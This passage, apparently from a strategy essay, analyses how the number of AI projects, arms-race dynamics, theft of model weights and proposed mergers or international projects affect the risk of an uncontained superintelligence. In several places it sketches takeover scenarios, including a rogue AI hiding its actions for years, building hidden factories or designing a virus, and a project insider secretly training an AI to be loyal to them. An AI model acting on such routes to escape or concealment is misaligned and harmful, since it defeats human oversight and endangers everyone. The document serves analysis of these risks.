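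Goertzel is right about that problem, but it is only one of several. The makers still have to state the nanny's goals precisely enough for a system that controls the world's robots, which he concedes is a "tough problem, without a perfect solution". He proposes giving the nanny a further goal of being open to the suggestion that it has misread the others, but accepts that it could misread that one too. He also assumed an AI with goals written out explicitly in its design, and thought the difficulty might be more serious for an AI whose designers poorly understood its internal workings. The leading models of 2026, with their billions of trained weights, are much closer to the second kind, so Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is stronger now than when they made it.

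A guardian whose intelligence stays at a fixed level could also be overtaken by a rival. When asked how the nanny would notice a smarter rival, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. But a rival project would have its own AI, perhaps only a few months behind. Since the nanny cannot quickly become more intelligent, it has to find every such project before that project's AI catches up, and missing one could be enough for containment to fail. It therefore needs near-total surveillance from the start. Goertzel accepted that installing such a system would take either one party acting without permission or much closer cooperation between the great powers.

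Turchin and colleagues suggest that the guardian could be far less intelligent than Goertzel's. The lowest of their four levels is little more than a surveillance network that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. The next two are a large, data-driven AI built by an international project and a network of narrow AI police, and the highest is Goertzel's nanny. The lower levels pose less danger from the AI itself, but they turn the dilemma into a political problem, because somebody has to agree on the ban and use force against those who break it. Turchin and colleagues think an agency able to do this would amount to a world government.

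### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky accepted that the system must act on the world, but proposed that it act only once. In what he calls a pivotal act, the first controllable superintelligence does something that ensures nobody can build an uncontrolled one. His usual example, meant as an illustration rather than a plan, is to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. However, people could make more chips, so the system would have to keep stopping them for as long as the danger lasted. That ongoing enforcement would have the same problems as Goertzel's nanny.

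Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, doubts that the first capable AI could use dramatic means to stop other projects. He assumes its developers have solved alignment, in the sense that the AI does what they tell it to do. If progress from human-level AI to superintelligence is fairly slow, an early system would have to rely on ordinary methods, such as sabotaging other projects' software and then monitoring the world for new ones. That might fail or escalate into a nuclear war. A company's leaders might also lack the nerve to try. Herd thinks a government would be more likely to try, with a higher risk of escalation.

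If nobody acts, more and more groups will have obedient AIs capable of improving themselves. Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which attacking is each player's best move regardless of what the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. He expects the first attacker to win by hiding its AI while it improves itself. The danger in his scenario comes from the people giving the orders, and he thinks the most ruthless of them will probably move first. A superintelligence can therefore be uncontained because its owner deliberately removed the limits, as well as because it escaped.

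A commenter on Herd's post objected that to defeat everyone else and stay in power, the first attacker would have to keep new rivals from appearing, which is itself a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker would fail too. Herd replied that an act can be possible but difficult and bloody, so decent people would put it off while others might not. That supports his fear about who will act, but not his stronger claim that early systems will be too weak to act at all. After the discussion, he revised his conclusion to say that the first groups with such an AI would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky.

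An AI built to stop rival projects gives those rivals a reason to attack first. Turchin and colleagues point out that if the first superintelligence is American, it would have to stop a project in China, which could be an act of war. A country that saw such a system coming might use nuclear weapons to prevent its completion. They compare the system to the doomsday machine imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, a bomb able to kill everyone, whose construction could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. Even the intention to build such an AI could attract the attention of foreign and domestic intelligence services. If rival AIs were nearly finished, trying to shut them down could start a war between AIs, with humanity caught between them.

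This is a serious objection to the pivotal act, and it partly applies to containment too. A foreign government cannot easily see what limits a company has placed on its AI, and the company or its own government could lift them at any time. A contained superintelligence may therefore look almost as threatening from abroad as one built for conquest. Some strategists hope to turn that fear into a deterrent by having states threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

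Even a successful pivotal act would leave a few people with enormous power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, lists takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by the AI. Making the AI obedient reduces only the risk of takeover by the AI.

### Dewey's four strategies

Dewey identified four types of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk. He thought any of them would have to work despite many projects being unable or unwilling to make their AI safe, and even if states took over projects or restricted them. The table compares the four types by their effect on the dilemma.

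| Strategy | What stops the other projects | Does a superintelligence have to act on the world? |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination | Governments, by agreement | No |
| Sovereign AI | A superintelligence acting independently on a global scale | Yes |
| AI-empowered project | The people running one project, with powers their AI gives them | Yes, directly or through its plans |
| Other decisive technological advantage | Whoever has some other dominant technology | No |

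Containing one system is not among the four, but it could help with some of them. A project that keeps its AI safe for a few months might use that time to persuade governments to cooperate. That is a separate task, though, and a laboratory could be excellent at containment and have no plan for persuading governments.

According to Turchin and colleagues, Dewey also distinguished proactive AIs from reactive ones. A proactive AI stops others from being built, if necessary by starting a war. A reactive AI lets them appear and only limits the damage or makes their growth safe. This is less provocative, and a rival government might accept a reactive AI that treated every country's systems alike. But a reactive AI has to be able to beat a dangerous system that already exists, while a proactive one only has to find the developers and their chips before the system is built.

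A decisive advantage from some other technology does not remove the problem of power either. Turchin and colleagues mention advanced nanotechnology and robotic weapons as possible sources. A country that had them could shut down every foreign AI project without using a superintelligence, but it could also keep its own project running, and other countries would be unable to stop it. International coordination is the only one of the four strategies that needs neither a freed superintelligence nor a single dominant power, though treaties have their own difficulties.

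### The same safeguards everywhere

A less forceful approach is for every project to adopt the safeguards of the most careful one. Turchin and colleagues doubt that the team with the best theory of safety will also build the first superintelligence, so they want safety researchers to persuade the other teams. They suggest selling safety as a product or service, with customer support, because that might reach more developers than a published paper. Developers would have a selfish reason to buy it, because an AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it is more useful to them and less likely to kill them.

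This could greatly reduce the risk from accidents. In the illustration above, halving the risk at all ten projects did far more good than eliminating it at one. But it works only if the safeguards don't make an AI much slower or less capable. Otherwise, each project in the race gains by leaving them out while the others keep them. Turchin and colleagues note that a tool that can align an AI with any goal can also align it with a dangerous and selfish one.

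Turchin and colleagues also propose selling safe, limited AI so cheaply that nobody has an economic reason to build another. A company that can rent a good model for a few dollars will seldom train its own, but the leading projects want to own the best model, and states want military power that doesn't depend on a foreign supplier. Widespread access to American models did not stop Chinese companies from building competing ones, and in some cases it helped them.

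Partial adoption could create a false sense of security that makes an unsafe system harder to notice. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems*, a 2025 blog post by a programmer who once worked at the Montreal AI institute Mila, describes a world in which nine laboratories have built safe systems and one has not. People see mostly safe AI and conclude that the problem has been solved. They start to worry only when they notice harm, and a superhuman system might hide what it was doing for years.

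### Many AIs against one

All of this matters less if one uncontained superintelligence is not enough to cause a catastrophe. The main reason to think so is that other AIs would exist alongside it. Turchin and colleagues describe a network of many AIs whose combined intelligence is much greater than that of any rogue member. The network would restrain a rogue AI much as an immune system stops a single cancerous cell from multiplying without limit. The AIs would also have different goals, so a mistake in one set of goals would not determine the whole outcome. Elon Musk and the other founders of OpenAI had a similar idea in 2015, when they proposed to spread AI as widely as was safely possible.

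Turchin and colleagues explain how projects that share their ideas, data and results might grow into a network. Because members would share every advance, none could get far ahead of the others, and outsiders would fall behind. A member that stopped sharing would draw attention to itself, as German scientists did in 1939 when they stopped publishing on uranium. If one AI left the network to improve itself without limits, the rest would still be more intelligent than it for some time, perhaps long enough to stop it.

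Whether this would work depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. Herd cites an analysis by Eli Tyre, which argues that defence is likely to fail if future wars are decided by technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if someone can develop and use that technology cheaply or in secret. These conditions may well hold for biological weapons. An attacker needs only one virus that works, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and get it to billions of people. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and mention a giant nuclear bomb as another local action that could kill everyone before the network responded.

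People could also try to limit the damage any one AI can do. dynomight compares this to spreading out a population to survive nuclear bombs. The heaviest American warhead causes heavy damage within about three kilometres. That area would hold only 1,213 people at the average population density of the continental United States, but Manhattan is about 670 times as dense. Spreading people out would work against a bomb, at an enormous cost, but it might not work against an intelligent opponent. For example, if people lived in separate groups of five million to stop a virus from spreading, an AI could design one that birds carry.

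Defence against a rogue AI looks much more plausible if chips remain the bottleneck on self-improvement. If AI can improve quickly through software alone, a rogue system on a modest number of hidden chips could overtake its opponents before they noticed. But if progress depends on large-scale experiments, the rogue system would need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and the defenders would own most of them. Herd imagines a rogue AI that avoids this by building its own factories underground or far from Earth, but that would take time, and in the early stages the AI would depend on supplies that people could trace.

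One uncontained superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe, especially if it appears early or has a lot of computing power. The claim that it certainly would be enough is too strong, but the argument for prevention doesn't depend on it, because Dewey's formula works with any risk p above zero. A strong defence could still make p small enough for other dangers to matter more.

But mutual defence requires leaving the defending AIs uncontained, because they need access to networks, laboratories and perhaps weapons to stop a rogue AI. The world would have to trust many powerful systems, and their owners, not to turn on one another. Herd thinks a handful of superintelligences controlled by governments might coexist for a while, as nuclear powers have done, but not indefinitely. The nuclear standoff has had only nine participants so far, and he expects the number of AIs to keep growing.

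### How one project creates others

Even a careful laboratory can accidentally make new projects possible if its work is stolen. The 2025 blog post describes a scenario in which the United States and China both build safe systems, and Russia panics and rushes to build its own with stolen intellectual property and black-market chips. Russian scientists lack the others' experience and build an unsafe system that looks safe to them. They gradually trust it with more of the government, until a hostile AI controls a state with nuclear weapons. No such thing has happened, but in the scenario the theft makes a third project possible so soon.

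Stealing a contained system's weights would be the most direct route to an uncontained system of the same ability, and would leave the original developer with almost no lead over the thief. Most of the containment would not transfer with the weights, because it consists of things the developer does around the model, such as monitoring its behavior and deciding who may use it. The thief could also retrain the model to remove habits of caution.

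Distillation works more slowly, but its effect is already visible. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation has halved the American lead over China, stopping it completely would roughly double the time that containment provides. A rival can distill a model without the developer losing control of it, because the rival needs only the answers that the developer sells to its customers.

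Open release spreads a model furthest, because anyone can download the weights. Most people who download a model have neither the chips nor the wish to build a superintelligence, but any group that has both counts as another project in Dewey's formula. A developer that releases a model safely below the self-sustaining threshold also has to consider what others could add to it later.

Besides containing a system, security therefore serves to limit the number of projects, though it can't keep that number at one. Turchin and colleagues point out that rival inventors filed the first two telephone patent applications within three hours of each other on 14 February 1876. When many people work on the same problem with similar tools, a second group can find a solution without stealing it. Good security might extend a lead over well-equipped competitors from months to about a year, and it might shut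 out poorer groups for much longer.

It also conflicts with the idea of mutual defence. The open network that Turchin and colleagues describe relies on sharing data and results, and Bostrom has criticised such openness because it could speed up dangerous research. A release that equips many defenders can also equip an attacker. Wide sharing could make everyone safer if defence is easier than attack, but if attack is easier, each release adds to the danger. Developers have to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone knows which is easier, and they can release a closed model later but cannot take back published weights.

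## How the number of projects changes the danger

Theft and open release matter partly because they create more projects, and each project is another chance for something to go wrong. Dewey's formula gives the chance that every project avoids a catastrophe. Turned around, it gives the chance that at least one of N projects, each with an independent risk p, causes one:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If six projects each carry an independent 5% risk, their combined risk is 26%. The combined risk is lower if the projects use the same methods, because they then tend to fail together. Racing may make projects less careful, which would raise the risk.

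### Shared methods

The leading developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so their systems may share flaws. Suppose about half of each project's 5% risk comes from a common flaw that would make all six fail together, and the rest comes from its own mistakes. The combined risk is then about 17%. If the common flaw accounted for the whole 5%, the combined risk would be 5% regardless of the number of projects.

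The average number of failures is the same in all these cases, but a shared flaw makes the failures happen together. That weakens any plan in which many AIs restrain a rogue one, because the others could have the same flaw. There is little evidence on how much of the risk is shared. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 could reflect a weakness in methods both companies use, or separate mistakes.

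### The most optimistic project decides

Projects also disagree about how dangerous it is to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups that can each take a step that affects everyone. They assume that every group wants what is best for the world and honestly estimates the step's value. Some estimates are too high and some too low. Only one group has to act, so the group with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

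In their model, each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One group deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 50% with four groups and 79% with nine, the number of leading companies listed earlier. This can happen even if none of the groups is selfish or reckless.

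Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that involves both disagreement and fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used, so a bomb of enormous power might be possible. He told nobody until war broke out, then confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. This set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

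Groups can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, or by each demanding a higher estimate before acting. If only one group is willing to go ahead, it should suspect it has made a mistake. In one version of the model, a group should act on any estimate above zero if it is the only group, but should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if there are two groups, and above 1 if there are four. These remedies depend on good faith, and a company that expects to profit from going ahead has a reason to trust its own optimism.

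Merging the groups helps much more if they also pool their judgement. In the example above, four groups that acted on the average of their estimates would wrongly go ahead about 2% of the time. If they merged and let one leader decide, they would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The calculation assumes that the groups' errors are independent, so pooling would help less if all four relied on the same faulty evidence.

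The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule against acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who ignore a cautious majority are sometimes right, and the world usually recovers when they are wrong. Thomas Austin imported at most two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859, which led to a plague, but Australians survived to fight it. But history cannot include a mistake that nobody survived, so it is a poor guide to building an uncontained superintelligence.

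### How a race lowers safety

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who fear falling behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI. It compares several powers taking this gamble to "global Russian roulette". If three powers each accepted an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27%.

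Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how competition produces such risks. It has the following rules:

- Each project has a capability c, which is its skill at building AI. This is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each project chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- The project with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a project down.
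- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A project values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. If it is 0, the project does not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every project knows every other's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its chance of success is then also about s − Δ. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

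s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is the gap divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. With the same number of projects, halving the enmity to 0.25 would raise safety to 0.8 and reduce the risk to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

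More projects make the race more dangerous here because they narrow the average gap between the two most capable projects. With n projects, that gap is μ ÷ (n + 1). When μ is 1, it is a third for two projects and a sixth for five.

The result also depends on what the projects know. The table uses the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a project as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. When μ is 6, that advantage helps six times as much as dropping all precautions.

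| What each project knows | Two projects, μ = 1 | Five projects, μ = 1 | Two projects, μ = 6 | Five projects, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More projects usually mean more risk, but when skill matters a great deal and each project knows only its own capability, five are safer than two. Only weak projects cut corners in that case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in the other two situations, where projects know everyone's capability or no one's. That is slightly too strong, because their formula gives no risk for either two or five projects when no one's capability is known and μ is 6.

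In this model, the danger is never greater when projects know no one's capabilities, including their own, than when they know some or all of them. A leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risk to stay ahead, and a project that knows it is weak takes more risk to catch up. But if projects already know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can lower the risk, as it does in the table when μ is 1, or raise it, as it does when μ is 6.

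The model leaves out the danger of a second system, because the race ends with the first AI and the losing projects never finish theirs. The risk in the model therefore comes only from the winner's carelessness, whereas the formula at the start of this section counts a possible failure at every project. In a real race, both effects could apply.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. If it mainly hurt the firm that caused it, a runner-up would have less to fear from a reckless leader and so less reason to overtake it. An expensive accident at one company might work this way, but the escape of a superintelligence would not.

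### What later models change

In the older model, precautions slow a project down but don't draw on a limited budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. The model also has a critical market size, above which companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Mergers can help in some of the situations the paper studies, but not in all of them.

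*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the effect. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also delays the company's earnings and lowers its chance of becoming the market leader.

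A company that slows down by itself removes only its own part of the danger, while it bears the whole cost of arriving late. It therefore needs a large benefit before it will accept another month of delay. Gan calls this the hurdle, and measures it as the fall in total hazard if every company waited that month:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount on later earnings, κ is how strongly a head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the market. A rule that slows every company equally removes the head start, so the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25% a month. The formula also gives r for a single company (N = 1).

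| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. When he starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The model also stops working as intended if the period would take less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of κ then makes companies choose the assumed pace.

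Going from three companies to two cuts the risk by 22 points, but going from two to one cuts it by 47. Removing the last rival matters most because the contest continues as long as one rival remains. A country that merged all its companies while one equal rival stayed outside would therefore gain much less than if the merger left no rival.

Gan holds total hazard constant when the number of companies changes, as long as they all move at the same speed. The increase from 53% to 81% therefore comes entirely from faster research, not from extra chances to fail. He also calculates the risk when each company has its own fixed hazard. Each company may then slow down as rivals join, because its chance of winning the prize shrinks, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one company to five.

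When one of three companies slows to the common pace alone, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, close to the figure for a race between two. The model would predict roughly this result if a company chose permanent restraint, and Anthropic's six-week delay was far smaller than that.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published each advance immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real companies publish late and keep some research private. Their advances also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. Openness could therefore slow a race among a fixed group of companies but also bring new ones into it.

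The role of information changes when companies can react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. The danger starts when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the safety limit:

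- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- If it is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and moving at the pace of safety are stable. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer stable, but a strategy of pacing is.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off if both paced. But if one firm expects the other to race whatever happens, it earns slightly more by racing too. An executive who says slowing down is pointless because rivals won't follow could therefore be right about the incentives, even though another stable outcome is better for everyone.

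Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, as long as the firms recognise the danger and a disaster would hurt them both. Faster progress in safety also helps, but secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can hide a new model for several months, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range cooperation survives only if the delay is short enough. This differs from Armstrong's result because the projects in his model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what they learn. Real companies often change their plans, so openness about internal AI models would probably help more than his model suggests, if the companies are ready to respond when a rival speeds up.

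Two firms may be too few to represent the current situation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part in the real race. With more participants, it is more likely that one will underestimate the danger and restart the race, another instance of the unilateralist's curse.

### A single Western project

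The history of the atomic bomb gives some support for concentrating talent in one project. Scientists on the Manhattan Project investigated whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Turchin and colleagues contrast this with later programmes, in which the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops and Indian workers dropped explosives while assembling their country's first device. They suggest that a first concerted effort in AI might likewise be better planned than its imitators. But the Manhattan Project did not prevent the later programmes, and Soviet spies inside it helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb.

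In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western countries' AI projects would be bad on balance because it would concentrate too much power, though they stress their uncertainty.

Merging Western companies' projects into one would reduce racing between the companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. How much this helps depends on what would happen without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could control much of the harm from competition by regulating several separate companies. They also point out that rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible.

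Events in September 2026 supported only part of this. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for slower development, the heads of several competing American companies backed him. That month the heads of six AI and chip companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose terms include internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. But the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company gains as much from racing as before. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in his model would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would also speed up their research, which would cancel part of the benefit.

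The effect on the race with China is less clear. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, four equal companies that pooled their chips by merging would do research twice as fast as each did alone. The United States might then have a longer lead and could slow down at the most dangerous stage. But Hadshar and Davidson think China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large bureaucracy could also slow the American project. If leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it politically hard to pause even with a long lead.

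The Armstrong model gives a way to weigh these effects. When American companies merge, the runner-up becomes a Chinese company further back, instead of another American company a few months behind. Suppose the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If enmity stays at 0.4, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.75. But if the new contest is between two governments and enmity doubles to 0.8, safety rises only to about 0.38. If enmity grew by a larger factor than the gap, the merger would make the race more dangerous.

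Having only one project involves a similar trade-off for security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a large enough project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to be more useful against poorly equipped thieves than against China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive. A government could also require or provide strong security at several separate companies.

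Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to notice when one of them misuses its AI, and they have to sell good products to stay in business. A single project could keep its strongest systems for itself. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, which would leave fewer independent people able to resist a coup. Someone inside the project might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and no outside experts would be able to find out.

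Governments could let many companies adapt and sell a single project's models, and could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive, while a monopoly serves them only as long as the rules stay in force. They had seen no plan for a single project that dealt with this problem well enough.

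Their conclusion depends on how they rate the risks as well as on the effects they expect from a merger. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from its makers', below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a larger risk of dictatorship in return for even a modest reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

Some people support planning for a merger because they think rising costs will eventually force one. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. They also suggest intermediate arrangements. A central project could do only pretraining and safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Alternatively, several companies could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more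 capable model.

### Joint international projects

A project that several governments own could reduce the number of competitors without giving one country all the power. This matters more if self-improvement is fast. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice after a large enough intelligence explosion, even if no election or treaty gives it that role.

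The proposals differ most in whether other projects could continue. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member states would fund one secure institution to develop advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else. The looser label "CERN for AI" refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded together. CERN attracts scientists with equipment that no single university could afford, but it has no authority to close other laboratories. An AI institute that copied it exactly would add a project to the race. That could still help if the institute were careful and drew staff and chips away from less careful companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project can sometimes improve welfare.

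More recent designs focus more on why a leading country would join. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might build AGI together, and its related note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. In a Forethought podcast about the series, Hadshar discusses an "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The podcast also covers voting rules that might make a US-led coalition workable. Forethought describes the series as work in progress, and these designs are still far from a plan that governments could adopt.

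A coalition led by the United States would be easier to form than one that included China, but it would leave in place the rivalry that matters most in Gan's model. Including China would remove that rivalry but create a harder problem inside the project, because its largest members would distrust each other and each would want access to the results. They would also have to agree on who could order a halt.

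A joint project's voting rules affect its safety. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a good decision, as with vetoes on the UN Security Council. Requiring unanimous consent to train a stronger model would let the most cautious member block the training, while requiring unanimous consent to stop would let the most optimistic member keep the project going. To guard against irreversible mistakes, a project could therefore require broad agreement to continue and let a smaller group call a pause. Members who want to win a race may not accept that arrangement.

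### What a merger must achieve

One project is safer than N independent projects, each with risk p, if its risk is lower than 1 − (1 − p)^N. Six projects with a 5% risk each have a combined risk of about 26%, so a merged project could be five times as dangerous as each of the originals and the world would still be slightly safer.

The limit on the merged project's risk is lower under more realistic assumptions. If about half of each project's risk comes from a common flaw, the limit falls to 17%. If all of the risk does, the merged project has to be safer than each of the originals. If the risks are independent but one of the six projects stays outside, the merger of the other five has to keep its risk below 23%. If that merger also creates a 10% chance that its leaders seize power, and this would be as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, the limit for its other risks falls to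 14%.

These limits take p as fixed, but the six projects might have had a higher p because they were racing. If so, a merger that ends the race prevents more harm than the formula suggests. Much of that benefit disappears if the merged project is still racing against a foreign rival.

The merger also has to reduce the number of dangerous attempts, not just the number of organisations. If six teams inside one project each trained their own self-improving system, N would still be six. Staff who disagreed with the project's decisions could also leave and start another, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. To last, the merger would need a way to stop them from repeating the work elsewhere, which would give the project even more power over the people best able to criticise it.

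Gan's common rule could slow companies as much as a merger without creating a single owner. But it would work only if inspectors could tell how much computing power each company was using for research. The managers of a merged project could check this in their own records. A merger is therefore easier to justify where separate companies can hide their research, provided outsiders can still inspect the merged project.

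## The case for building advanced AI first

Anthropic builds advanced AI even though it fears the technology and each new project adds another chance of failure. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls AI possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and the company's decision to develop it "a calculated bet". Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

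The bet has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not this project does.
2. This project would build it more safely than whoever else would.
3. Its taking part does not speed up the others much.
4. If it gets ahead, it can spend its lead on safety.

Suppose for now that only the first advanced AI matters. Let a be the chance of a catastrophe if the careful project builds it, and b the chance if a rival does. Let q be the chance that a rival builds it if the careful project stays out. Building lowers the risk only if

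a < q × b

With a at 10%, b at 15% and q at 0.9, staying out leaves a risk of 13.5%, so building is safer. The two choices are equally risky when q is two-thirds. If q is only 0.5, staying out leaves a risk of 7.5%, so building increases the danger even though the project is much safer than its rival.

### What developers and officials say

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's approach as a "middle way". He thinks holding back would deprive people of the benefits of AI or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but that rushing would be reckless. He hopes a company that builds carefully and still makes money will push its rivals to compete on safety, in a "race to the top". By September 2026 he thought the middle way also required slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

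In Washington, the feared rival is usually China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes several people who want the United States or a group of democracies to get ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The more common aim in American politics was to keep a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require racing to superintelligence.

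Anthropic likewise argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and can do so if they don't squander their advantage in computing power. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would help China. This concern fits the political mood that Amodei (2026) observed in *The Adolescence of Technology*, with AI's opportunities driving more political decisions than its risks.

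### Whether someone else would build it

The claim that others would carry on if one company stopped building advanced AI is hard to dispute. If Anthropic had closed in late 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have had models of similar ability. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

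But q depends on who is deciding. Every company can reason this way, and each one that does and acts on it becomes the "someone else" the others cite. A government that decides for all its companies faces a lower q, because only foreign projects would remain. Several governments acting together could lower it further.

Governments have already shown some power over the companies. In mid-2026, as Fortune reported, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But those orders applied to finished models, and stopping research inside a laboratory would be harder.

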